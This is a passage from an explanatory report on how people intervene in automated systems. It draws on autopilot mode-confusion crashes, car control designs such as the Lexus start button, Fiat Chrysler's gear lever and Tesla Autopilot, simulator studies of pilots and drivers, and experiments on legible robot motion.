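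The crew could have disconnected the autopilot at once with a button on the control column, but as the tailplane moved, that stopped being enough. When they disconnected it at about 700 feet, the tailplane stayed where it was, and somebody still had to trim it back. The captain took over at about 510 feet without knowing the tailplane's position. An automatic protection against stalling had already increased the thrust, which pushed the nose up because the engines hang below the wings. The captain tried to continue the landing and then decided to go around, which added more thrust. The nose rose to about 53 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

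The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) concluded that the captain probably either did not realize the autopilot was on or believed he could keep overriding it. He might have picked up that belief on the Boeing 747, or confused this function with another A300 function that did let a pilot steer against the autopilot for a while.

The crew had some feedback. The column was unusually heavy, a wheel beside the pilots turned as the tailplane moved, and an indicator showed the tailplane's position. But the pilots could not see the wheel or the indicator while looking ahead, and the cockpit was dark. In manual flight, a sound warned of tailplane movement, but Airbus had redesigned the system so that the sound was silent when the autopilot was engaged. The operating manual warned that pushing against the autopilot in these two modes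 could be hazardous, but the crew did not connect that warning with the heavy column.

Other crews had made the same mistake and survived. In 1985, 1989 and 1991, pilots of Airbus A300 and A310 aircraft pushed against the autopilot until the tailplane was badly out of position. Near Helsinki in 1989, the captain recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand. The 1991 crew, at Moscow, climbed and descended steeply four times while believing that the autopilot was still engaged. At one point the nose was almost vertical and the airspeed fell to 30 knots. They regained control after reducing thrust and unintentionally activating the electric trim. Although the crew recovered, counting Moscow as a successful intervention would misleadingly suggest that they understood what was happening.

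Airbus responded to these incidents in June 1993 with a modification that made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard on the controls in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus recommended the modification but did not require it, so China Airlines postponed it until the flight computers needed repair. The French authorities made it mandatory four months after the Nagoya crash. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve causes of the crash, including the first officer's slip, poor coordination between the pilots, the design of the go lever, the missing warning and the delay in requiring the modification. It did not rank them, so the list does not show how much a better warning alone would have helped.

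A pilot who knows what the automation is doing can still fail to restrain it by force. In September 1993, an Air France 747 began an automatic go-around just before landing in Tahiti. According to the FAA, the pilot held the throttles back by hand and continued the landing, but one lever slipped and went to full forward thrust. The aircraft veered off the runway into a lagoon, with only four minor injuries. An override that a person must hold in place stops working when they lose their grip, as the restaurant workers holding the dancing robot also found.

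### The Lexus near San Diego: a button that needed three seconds

On 28 August 2009, a Lexus dealer near San Diego lent an ES 350 to Mark Saylor, a highway patrol officer whose own car was in for service. That evening the accelerator stuck while Saylor was driving with three family members. A passenger called the emergency services. The car reached more than 100 miles per hour before it hit another vehicle at the end of the highway and crashed into a riverbed. All four people in the Lexus died.

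The sheriff's report, in a file on the crash from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2009), traces the fault to an unclipped rubber floor mat made for a Lexus sport utility vehicle. When investigators put the same type of mat in another ES 350 and pressed the accelerator by hand, the mat trapped the pedal every time.

The car had a start button instead of an ignition key. A quick press switched the engine off in park, but when the car was moving, the driver had to hold the button for three seconds, as the trade magazine Automotive Fleet explained after the crash. The delay guards against accidentally cutting the engine, which can affect the brakes and power steering. But a driver whose first press does nothing may well press again instead of holding the button, and repeated short presses would never stop the engine. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Toyota's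 runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats*, Saylor's car would have travelled 528 feet in three seconds, a speed of 120 miles per hour.

Nothing on the dashboard explained this rule. In an investigation that began two years before the crash, NHTSA had surveyed owners of the model and found that few knew about the delay. NHTSA's *VRTC Memorandum Report EA07-010* adds that the owner's manual mentioned the procedure but not the three-second duration. By late 2009 the manual gave the duration, according to IEEE Spectrum's *More On Runaway Luxury Cars*. Saylor's own car, another Lexus, had the same kind of button, and its manual also explained the three-second hold. The sheriff's investigator still thought it unlikely that Saylor knew about it.

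The most useful evidence comes from a customer who had borrowed the same car a few days earlier. He accelerated hard to merge in front of a truck, and the car kept accelerating to 80 or 85 miles per hour after he lifted his foot. He braked steadily and pressed the button "a few times", which did nothing. Once the brakes had slowed the car to 25 or 30 miles per hour, he pulled over, shifted into neutral and stopped, then freed the pedal from under the mat. Like Saylor, he owned a Lexus IS 250, and he told the investigator that he had never heard of the three-second hold. He reported the problem when he returned the car, but evidently no one fixed the mat.

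The hold could stop the engine, and shifting into neutral could disconnect it without a delay. Neutral was not an obvious remedy for everyone, since many owners in the NHTSA survey complained about finding it in the lever's zigzag slot. In NHTSA's tests, braking alone took more than 1,000 feet to stop the car, compared with less than 200 feet normally. Saylor's brakes showed signs of long, heavy use, and one witness saw the car moving at only about 25 miles per hour on the shoulder before it sped past her within about a minute.

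Nobody knows whether Saylor pressed the button or tried neutral. Fire and impact had damaged the car's data recorder too badly for technicians to read it. After the crash the lever was in drive, but an occupant could have moved it after the impact. The sheriff's report concludes that events were beyond Saylor's control "regardless of what he did or did not do". That conclusion is too strong, because another driver had stopped the same car with the same fault, though perhaps with brakes in better condition. The sheriff's interviews do show that a Lexus owner might not know about the three-second hold. The earlier driver did not know about it, and neither did another recent borrower, whose own Lexus had a push-button ignition.

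In December 2011, NHTSA proposed a rule that holding any such button for half a second would switch off the engine, whether or not the car was moving. At 120 miles per hour, a car covers 88 feet in that time instead of 528. Drivers would also no longer have had to learn each manufacturer's timing, although a very quick jab might still have been too short. A decade later, NHTSA had not adopted the rule.

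### The Fiat Chrysler lever that returned to the centre

A conventional automatic gear lever stays where the driver puts it, so its position shows which gear the car is in. In some models, Fiat Chrysler replaced it with an electronic lever that sprang back to the centre after every movement. The driver pushed it forward or pulled it back to change gear, then had to check the letters on the lever or the dashboard to see which gear the car was in. If a driver pushed for park and stopped one step short, the lever's position and feel were the same as in park.

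Drivers got out of cars that they believed were in park, sometimes with the engine running, and the cars rolled away. The mistake began with an intervention, because the driver had tried to keep the car still by shifting into park. Afterwards the driver may have had to catch a moving car on foot. Pushing the lever again until the display showed P would have worked, but this was easy only for someone who knew that the earlier push had failed.

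Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.1 million vehicles worldwide in April 2016 because of their gear lever, among them Jeep Grand Cherokees, Dodge Chargers and Chrysler 300s. NHTSA had judged the lever unintuitive and its visual and tactile feedback poor. By the time of the recall, the company knew of 212 crashes and 41 injuries that might have involved the lever. In June the actor Anton Yelchin died when his Grand Cherokee, one of the recalled vehicles, rolled down his driveway and pinned him.

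The cars sounded a chime and displayed a message if the driver opened the door without selecting park. But a driver who believes the car is in park may mistake the chime for a reminder about keys or lights. The recall therefore added software that automatically put the car into park if the driver was about to get out with the car in another gear. This follows Bainbridge's rule that a system should respond by itself when the safe response is simple and inexpensive.

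Aircraft regulators had dealt with part of this problem years earlier. According to the FAA, a special condition for the A320's autopilot required a display of the active mode and did not accept a button's position as a substitute. Car drivers, however, had learned over decades to rely on the lever's position. When a small illuminated letter replaced that cue, they had to check a display they had never needed before.

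### Key Largo: an override that also removed the braking

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a partial driving automation system. It steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching and stay ready to act. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

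McGee had his foot on the accelerator. In a Tesla of that time, pressing the pedal overrode the automatic speed control, so the car would no longer brake for what was ahead, but the automatic steering stayed on. The design follows an old convention from ordinary cruise control, which also lets drivers speed up briefly by pressing the accelerator. But ordinary cruise control never brakes for obstacles, so pressing the pedal doesn't turn off any automatic braking. McGee took over part of the driving, perhaps without realizing it, while the steering continued as before.

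At the trial McGee testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in the way. Tesla's cars displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while the driver was pressing the accelerator, but a driver searching the floor for a phone could not see it. Lifting his foot off the accelerator might have restored the automatic braking, and braking himself would have stopped the car if he had looked up early enough. Neither action required special knowledge, but he did not know he needed to act.

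Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible because he was speeding, had overridden Autopilot and was not watching the road. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the responsibility and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla has appealed. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), describes a brief that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed in July 2026. They asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $129 million. They argued that very large awards discourage useful innovation.

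The verdict decided legal responsibility. A jury can hold a company partly liable without deciding which warning or pedal design would have prevented the crash, so the verdict is weaker evidence about design than the car's data, which established that the pedal was down. The data don't show what McGee believed at the time, and the only source for that is his later testimony.

### Car doors that need electricity

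Getting out of a car is also an intervention, and passengers may have to do it after a crash or during a fire. Many recent cars have electric door latches operated by a button. If the power fails, the button may stop working, and the occupants need a mechanical release. In some cars the front release is an unmarked lever near the window switches, and the rear one is under a mat or behind a cover. These releases provide the affordance of opening the door but lack a signifier to show passengers where they are or what they do. Passengers are also less likely than the owner to have read the manual, and smoke or injury may leave them no time to search.

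The familiar button works every day until the power fails, so people have no reason to learn about the manual release. A front passenger who happens to find the manual lever and uses it routinely is better prepared for a power failure than one who has always used the button correctly.

In September 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 174,000 Tesla Model Y cars from the 2021 model year after reports that the outside handles had stopped working. Some parents could not reach children inside, and a few broke a window. In December, the agency began examining a petition covering about 179,000 Model 3 cars from the 2022 model year. The petitioner said he had kicked out a window to escape a burning car because he did not know where the mechanical release was. Opening an investigation or examining a petition does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

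China has gone further with a mandatory standard, published in early 2026, that requires mechanical releases on both the inside and the outside of car doors. It takes effect for new models in January 2027. The outside release matters because a bystander who has never sat in that model may be the one trying to open the door. The standard also sets requirements for marking the inside release, so it addresses the missing signifier as well as the missing affordance.

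### Successful interventions and hindsight

Accident files can show that a particular failure is possible, and sometimes exactly how it happened. They cannot show how often people intervene successfully, because investigators usually don't open a file when a driver manages to stop a runaway car. Suppose the accelerator sticks for 1,000 drivers of one model and 20 drivers of another, and ten drivers of each model crash. Investigators would have ten crashes to study for each model, even though 1 per cent of the drivers crashed in the first and 50 per cent in the second.

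The investigations do contain some evidence of errors that did not end in an accident. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism estimated from reported incidents that A320 crews made a mode error and failed to notice it for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. Operators had flown the aircraft for 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, which would imply about 14 such errors. Most must have ended without a crash. The true number of errors could be higher, since the commission noted that crews reported few of them.

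According to the FAA, flight crews sent 64 accounts of ground proximity warnings to a confidential US reporting system between January 1983 and April 1991, and in at least 35 of them the crew credited the warning with preventing an accident. This suggests that trained people often respond well to a clear alarm. But 35 out of 64 is not a success rate, because reporting was voluntary and crews who ignored a warning and crashed could not report it.

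Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the decisive clue easier to pick out than it was at the time. Anyone who has read about Air Inter 148 will recognize "-33" as a dangerous descent, but the captain saw it among many other numbers, during a turn that had gone slightly wrong, with less than a minute left. The French commission cautioned that its analysis drew on knowledge that might differ substantially from what people knew at the time of the accident.

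Hindsight can also distort judgements about remedies. A driver whose car keeps accelerating must first decide whether the pedal, the engine or the brakes are at fault, and each possibility suggests a different action. Shifting into neutral seems obvious once someone has explained that the floor mat trapped the pedal. To find out whether a clearer button or a better-placed lever would help, researchers have to test it on people who do not already know what to do and count how many succeed.

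## Surveys and simulator studies of pilots and drivers

Airline pilots are a good test of whether training prevents mode confusion, because few users of automation get more training. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected written accounts from pilots who already flew the Boeing 737-300, watched crews learning to fly it, and took 20 of its pilots through a simulated flight designed to find gaps in their knowledge. All three studies concerned the flight management system, which can fly a programmed route and has separate modes for climbing, descending and approaching a runway.

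### What trained pilots did not know

The questionnaire went to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Pilots who had experienced problems may have been more likely to reply, so the replies show what kinds of problems occurred but not how common they were. In 28 reports, pilots described mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, the autopilot left vertical speed mode because the airspeed had gone outside its target range, and the rate of climb or descent could then change sharply.

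Six reports came from pilots who could not get out of approach mode when they needed to. In one case, air traffic control told a crew on final descent to hold their altitude and turn left 90 degrees. The pilots selected the modes for holding altitude and heading, but neither replaced approach mode, so they turned off all the automatic flight systems. Turning everything off is a reasonable last resort for someone who can fly by hand, but not for a lay user who cannot take over from the machine.

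Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews during 15 training sessions. The crews soon learned to carry out standard tasks, and most basic mistakes disappeared after the early sessions. But the crews still did not fully understand how the modes worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttle did during a normal takeoff but be unable to work out what it would do if the crew abandoned the takeoff.

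The simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco tested that situation directly. Fourteen of the 20 pilots averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated aircraft, and the other six were finishing their training. Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abort at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. The pilot has to disconnect the automatic throttle as well as pull back the levers, because below 64 knots it will advance them again to takeoff thrust.

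Sixteen of the 20 pilots left that step out. Three of them realized their mistake when the experimenters asked about it, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand, which the Air France pilot in Tahiti later tried without success. The other four gave the right answer at once, but one of them thought the step was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if he or she skipped it.

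The pilots did little better when the experimenters asked how to leave approach mode on the final descent. There are three ways to do it. Three pilots knew all of them, three knew two, seven knew none, and the other seven named at least one way that worked and at least one that did not. Six pilots expected that pressing the approach button again would switch the mode off. Someone used to a play and pause button might expect the same of the delivery robot.

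In another test, the experimenters cut off the glideslope, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The display indicated the failure by removing symbols. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the instrument. The experimenters did not time this precisely, but the result suggests that people may be slow to notice a robot's failure if the sign is a status light going out.

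Experience helped pilots avoid everyday slips. After entering a new target, a pilot still has to activate a mode that uses it, and five of the six trainees forgot to do so at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But Sarter and Woods found major differences between the groups on only three tasks. Routine flying gives pilots few chances to discover what they don't know about rare events, and the displays do little to correct their misunderstandings. The study included no untrained pilots, so it cannot show how much confusion training had prevented, but it does show that much confusion remained after training.

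The pilots overestimated their own knowledge. In an earlier survey by the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener, only about a fifth of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year's experience agreed that they still did not understand some modes and features. In the simulator study, more than 70 per cent of the pilots had trouble with each of seven tasks. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the pilots and aircraft differed and a question about a specific emergency is harder than a general statement. Still, people can report only the gaps they have noticed, so questionnaires will tend to miss the gaps that matter most in an emergency.

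Airlines had little time for the obvious remedy, more training. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports complaints from training managers that they didn't have enough time to teach the systems. When an airline found a better way to teach, it tended to shorten the course instead of producing more knowledgeable pilots. Woods and Sarter also heard advice that the most important thing to learn is when to switch the automation off.

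### The Strasbourg descent in a simulator

In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology re-created the suspected error behind the Air Inter crash. They told 12 airline pilots that the experiment was a test of a head-up display, a glass screen that shows flight data over the view ahead. The pilots called out autopilot settings, and an experimenter acting as co-pilot entered them. On the fourth approach, the experimenter deliberately chose vertical speed mode, so the aircraft descended at 3,200 feet per minute instead of at an angle of 3.2 degrees.

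| What the pilot did | Pilots | Time at 3,200 feet per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Spotted the steep descent at once and had the mode corrected | 1 | almost none |
| Took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet | 1 | about 28 seconds |
| Took manual control after losing about 2,800 feet | 6 | about 53 seconds |
| Took no action before hitting the ground | 4 | not applicable |

The times in the last column follow from the height lost. The six pilots who acted late were about 500 feet above the simulated ground, but at Strasbourg they would already have hit the mountain.

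All 12 pilots noticed that something was wrong, including the four who crashed. The rising speed and rate of descent confused and worried them. Two displays showed the mode, but 11 of the pilots never identified it. Some asked for a slightly shallower angle, but in vertical speed mode, changing the setting from 3.2 to 3.0 would only have slowed the descent to 3,000 feet per minute.

The seven who took manual control also did not know what had caused the descent. They meant to steady the aircraft before looking for the cause. This is a strong argument for an override that works in every mode, because such an override lets people act before they understand the problem. The delivery robot's improved stop button works in every mode, unlike pushing the control column at Nagoya.

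The experiment was hard on the pilots in some ways. None of them had flown an A320 or used a head-up display in an aircraft, and the simulator gave no ground warning. Somebody else had also made the error, and a pilot who has just called out the right setting has little reason to suspect a mistake. But the pilots had flown three practice approaches, and in the last part of the descent they only had to monitor it and look for the runway. Flying experience made no significant difference.

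Eye-tracking helps explain why pilots can miss or misunderstand a mode label that is in plain sight. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a simulator study in which 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles while the experimenters occasionally falsified the mode display. The pilots looked at basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode labels. They often failed to check a mode they had just selected or to notice an automatic change. Sometimes they looked at the label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

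Woods and Sarter likewise concluded that crews usually discover that the aircraft is in the wrong mode from its behaviour, which may leave too little time to recover. Designers should therefore signal mode changes through something people already watch or listen to. For a robot, that might be its posture or the sound of its motors.

### What drivers think their cars can do

Drivers don't have to take a course before using partial driving automation, so many start out knowing little more than its name. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers that gave them only the names of five systems. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with a third or fewer for each of the other names. A system's name can therefore act as a false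 signifier before a person has seen the controls.

Owning and regularly using a system does not necessarily correct the mistake. In the institute's 2022 survey of about 600 regular users, 53 per cent of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42 per cent of Tesla Autopilot users and 12 per cent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their vehicle as self-driving. All three systems require the driver to keep watching the road. The groups may have differed in ways other than their cars, and drivers who said they were comfortable may still have watched the road.

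In Perry and Ammari's *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), 16 US drivers explained how they thought their cars worked. Twelve drove Teslas, and all had owned their car for at least six months. Their theories were mostly about what the car could detect. One driver thought that too many moving people and vehicles overwhelmed it. Another had noticed that the system had trouble on empty roads in Montana and North Dakota, and concluded that it needed a steady supply of things to detect. A third believed that the car avoided only objects that looked like traffic cones.

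Nobody checked these theories against the software, but they could help drivers even if they were wrong. One driver had learned to take over whenever the painted lane line ran underneath a concrete barrier at a construction site. That rule was useful whatever the camera was actually detecting. Sudden braking on an open road was worse because drivers had no reliable sign that it was coming. One blamed the shadows of bridges, while another suspected an optical illusion but admitted to not knowing the cause.

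Tesla owners also learned the settings by trial and error. They had to drive with a style such as "Chill" or "Mad Max" to find out what it did. One driver chose "Chill" for a passenger's comfort, but found its steady speed on curved ramps nauseating and began taking over there. Another kept the shortest following distance because other cars cut in front when the gap was larger, even after reading that Tesla had blamed a crash on that setting.

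The drivers' confidence varied with the road. One driver found it exhausting to be ready to grab the wheel at every moment, but also said that on a highway "you can sing and dance and eat dinner in there" while holding the wheel and watching the road. This driver could not give a good answer to a survey question about whether they trust the car, because the answer depends on the road.

Perry and Ammari recruited through social media and at charging stations, and 13 of the 16 drivers were men, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. Most of the Tesla owners were using a beta version, and later software may have removed some of the faults they described. Neither point makes other owners less likely to have the basic problem, because even people who enjoy thinking about their car's software had to guess how it worked. Someone who has just borrowed the car has not had time to form even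 a mistaken theory.

### Knowing which mode is on

Drivers may also be unsure what the car is doing at a given moment. Lane keeping, emergency braking and traffic-light detection can be on or off separately, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites several studies of drivers' difficulty in telling which are active.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested one such display in 2019. It showed 80 volunteers videos of a Mercedes-Benz instrument panel, after giving half of them a short lesson on the symbols. Most volunteers could tell when the car was adjusting its speed, but most of those without the lesson struggled to recognize when the automatic steering was inactive. Those who had the lesson did better, but even they often could not explain why the steering had stopped.

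One of the earliest experiments on this problem suggests relying less on the eyes. In 1992 Abigail Sellen, Gordon Kurtenbach and William Buxton studied people using a text editor with one mode for typing and another for commands. Participants switched modes either with a key or by holding down a foot pedal, and some also had a visual cue. Both the pedal and the visual cue reduced mode errors, but the pedal was more effective.

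A second experiment compared a pedal that people had to keep pressing with one that locked in place. The pedal they had to keep pressing made the mode more obvious, so the benefit did not come simply from using a foot. People could feel that they were in the mode for as long as it lasted, and it ended when they released the pedal. With a lever that springs back to the centre, like Fiat Chrysler's, the mode continues after the driver lets go, but the driver can no longer feel which mode is on.

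Typing in the wrong mode is a minor and frequent error, so the result may not fully apply to rare emergencies. The person also has to know what holding the control does, and the driver in the Key Largo crash apparently did not.

Another drawback of a control that people must hold is that they can change the mode by accident. Several of Perry and Ammari's drivers had taken over without meaning to. One tapped the brake by reflex on entering a bend, which turned off the automation. The same driver had to keep some force on the wheel to prove that a person was there, but too much force would return the steering to the driver. "Oh, I didn't want it," the driver said. An override that anyone can perform by instinct is valuable in an emergency, but it also leads to accidental takeovers, much as a well-marked stop button leads to needless presses. Making the brake harder to use would be the wrong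 way to reduce them. A clear sound when control passes to the driver would make accidental takeovers easier to notice without making the override harder to perform.

### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured how drivers take over from automation far more often than what drivers understand about it. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game, until the car signals that the participant must take control. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 such experiments and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to respond. A car at 120 kilometres per hour travels almost 100 metres in that time.

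Drivers' average takeover times ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded sooner to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, and later if they were holding a phone or tablet. They were also faster if they had already faced a takeover in the same experiment, which makes the results harder to apply to lay users, who may face only one real emergency.

In a 2013 simulator study, Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds decided sooner but generally made worse decisions. A warning may therefore appear to work well if the experimenter records only when the driver touches the wheel.

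Reliable automation can delay a driver's response. De Winter and colleagues describe an experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues in which participants braked later when the automation had worked every time than when it had worked half the time. They may have assumed that it would deal with the obstacle. Skills can also fade. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people learned to keep a model aircraft pointing straight ahead and returned one or two years later. They regained the skill within about 15 minutes, which is quick for relearning but too slow for a driver who needs the skill within three seconds.

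A simulator leaves out the danger and, usually, the months of uneventful driving that make people stop watching. Participants also know they are in a study, so they may expect something to go wrong. These differences probably make people look more alert than they would be in their own cars, although the lack of danger may also make them less alert, because a participant who is slow to brake will not be hurt. A simulator also doesn't test whether someone would dare to intervene with a real machine. The results are more trustworthy for comparing two warnings under the same conditions than for predicting how many people would cope on a road.

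### Should driver and car share the wheel?

In the examples so far, the driver and the automation take turns, which engineers call traded control. In shared control, both act on the same task at the same time. The most studied version in cars works through touch. The automation gently turns the steering wheel towards the path it has calculated, and the driver, whose hands stay on the wheel, can feel this and go along with it or push against it. De Winter and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether traded or shared control is better, and their article grew out of ten years of debating the question in front of students.

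Abbink argues for shared control as long as drivers remain responsible for what the car does. A driver who continuously feels the automation's forces can learn what it tends to do and sense when it is going wrong. This is close to the continual feedback Norman wanted from autopilots.

In a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers with shared control stayed on the road, while all those who had let the car drive itself ran off it. Petermeijer and colleagues later compared shared control with traded control on a test track, using the same steering program for both. The program took the car uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Under traded control, the drivers took over, which switched the automation off. Under shared control, which they preferred, they could correct the path and keep the assistance, although the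 wheel resisted them.

De Winter replies that the failure before the bend was unlikely bad luck, and that people driving without automation cause most crashes. His best evidence is a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues on emergency steering around a pedestrian. The automation either steered correctly, did nothing or steered into oncoming traffic. With traded control, the experimenters disconnected the driver's wheel, so the driver could not override the automation, whether it was right or wrong. With shared control, drivers hit the pedestrian in some trials even when the automation steered correctly, because they still had to steer too.

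From these results, de Winter calculates the collisions to expect in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steers correctly in 990 and into traffic in ten:

| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Shared control with strong forces | 55 |
| Shared control with weak forces | 228 |

The automation alone has ten collisions because it avoids every pedestrian when it works and nobody can correct it when it fails. At 75 per cent reliability, the same reasoning gives 250 collisions, and de Winter reports that shared control would still do worse. But the reliability figures are assumptions, and the experiment involved an emergency that left a person almost no time to think. The experiment supports Bainbridge's rule that failures developing within seconds need an automatic response, but it does not show that a driver should be unable to correct a car drifting towards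 a barrier over ten seconds.

The benefits of shared control in ordinary driving are small. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 7.4 centimetres from the centre of their lane with shared control and 8.7 centimetres without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 kilometres per hour instead of 106, which increases the energy of a crash by about 15 per cent. The researchers could prevent the speeding by weakening the system's steering forces above a certain speed.

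Mode confusion is also still possible. When the car is already on the path the automation has calculated, the forces on the steering wheel may be too faint to feel, so the driver cannot tell from the wheel whether the system is on. Drivers may also switch the assistance off because they dislike a wheel that resists them.

Feeling a force is not enough if the person does not know what is causing it, as with the heavy control column at Nagoya. A shared steering wheel is safer only if the driver can feel what the automation is doing and can always overpower it.

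Petermeijer takes a middle position that depends on how much warning the car can give. If the car can recognize its limits well in advance and stop safely by itself, the driver and the car can take turns driving. Mercedes-Benz's first system of this kind, announced in 2021, operated only on certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 kilometres per hour and gave ten seconds' notice. On a busy city street, where trouble may come without warning, a driver whose hands are already on the wheel can respond sooner. This division between two kinds of road is a hypothesis. The boundary has not yet been measured, and it will move as automation improves.

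Petermeijer also doubts that keeping a driver's hands busy will keep the driver's mind on the road, and finds little evidence that it does. The driver in Perry and Ammari's study who accidentally took over the steering had met the car's hand-on-wheel requirement by resting an elbow on the armrest. In that position, the arm could pull constantly on the wheel whether or not the driver was paying attention.

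## Experiments on signals to bystanders

A driver holding a shared steering wheel can feel what the automation is doing, but a passer-by can learn about a robot only from its body, its surroundings or a phone. Designers have tried movement, lights, icons, sounds, speech and phone screens. Each can show a stranger what the machine is doing or what the stranger may do about it, but most experiments have tested only whether people understand what the machine is doing.

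### Motion that reveals a goal

A robot can signal through its movement, which needs no extra hardware and which people nearby tend to watch anyway. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if someone who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. When an arm reaches for one of two neighbouring cups, the direct path is predictable, but at first it looks much the same for either cup. A path that curves out to the right is less predictable, but it shows early on that the arm is going for the right-hand cup.

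The model behind this assumes that observers expect a robot not to waste effort. For each possible goal, it adds the cost of the path so far to the cost of the cheapest way to finish, then subtracts the cost of the cheapest path from the start. The result is the detour the robot would have made if that were its goal. If all the goals were equally likely at the start, then:

P(goal | motion so far) = exp(−detour for that goal) ÷ sum of exp(−detour) over all goals

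Suppose a third of the way along the direct path, the detour is 0 for the right-hand cup and 0.2 for the left-hand one. An observer should then give the right-hand cup a probability of only 55 per cent. On a bulging path, the detours might be 0.3 for the right-hand cup and 1.8 for the left-hand one, which raises the probability to 82 per cent. A legible planner takes the small detour to keep this probability high, and gives most weight to the beginning of the movement.

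Novices in online tests identified the robot's goal sooner from legible motion, but the effect was small. One reason is that people disagree about which path is efficient. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how a two-armed robot would reach for an object, each imagined a different path. Exaggerating the motion helped only up to a point. People who saw an extreme version were less confident about the goal and more likely to believe the robot was heading for neither object.

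*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) reports a test in which 18 people filled tea orders with a real robot. Each person had to work out which coloured cup the robot was reaching for and fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people identified the cup in 33 per cent less time with legible motion than with predictable motion. The whole task was not significantly faster, partly because some people looked back to check their guess.

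The robot also used a third kind of motion, which avoided collisions but was otherwise erratic. Some participants saw a purpose in it, and one said that the robot "tricked me". Bystanders may therefore read a message into movements that designers did not intend as signals.

### Which side will it pass?

The people making tea were standing still and had a reason to watch the arm. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) studied people walking towards a robot in a corridor two metres wide. Where a robot is going is obvious in a corridor, so the question became which side it would pass on.

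Each of 45 participants repeatedly met a wheeled robot that used five different steering strategies. The researchers measured how long before their closest approach the person and the robot had settled on paths that would keep their centres at least 80 centimetres apart, a comfortable clearance.

| What the robot's motion signalled | Paths settled before closest approach | Competence rating (1 to 9) |
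|---|---|---|
| Its destination | 0.08 seconds | 4.62 |
| Nothing deliberate | 0.28 seconds | 5.05 |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 seconds | 5.05 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 seconds | 5.66 |
| The side emerging from both parties' movements | 1.63 seconds | 5.75 |

Signalling a destination was no better than signalling nothing. The condition in which the robot chose a side at random is the most informative, because the choice ignored the person's preference and local custom. That robot's paths still settled about a second earlier than those of the robot that signalled nothing, so an early signal seems to help even when the robot picks the less convenient side. Robots using the two adaptive strategies also did more of the avoiding, so part of their advantage may have come from moving out of the way.

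Goyal and colleagues chose the timing measure after seeing that their questionnaire showed no difference in how well people thought they could tell where the robot was heading, so the timing result is more tentative than a planned one would be.

A second group of 45 people walked the corridor while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Their ratings no longer differed between strategies, but their movements did. The paths settled 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with the best strategy and 0.81 seconds before it with no signal. Earlier work on legible motion had mostly assumed an attentive observer, but this result suggests motion can guide people who pay it little attention. The robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second, less than a third of the participants' walking speed, so a faster robot would leave people less time to respond.

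Robots in workplaces cannot always use such motion. *But Where Are You Going?* points out that a robot's safety system typically responds to a hazard with an emergency stop, which overrides any planned movement. People nearby then have to find out some other way what the robot was doing.

### Showing what a stuck robot is trying to do

Someone who wants to help a stuck robot needs to know what it was trying to do and why it failed. *Help, Anyone?* (2016), a paper on robots that ask their users for help, cites an earlier study by Ono of people who met a stuck robot. The robot had to communicate its intention for the encounter to succeed.

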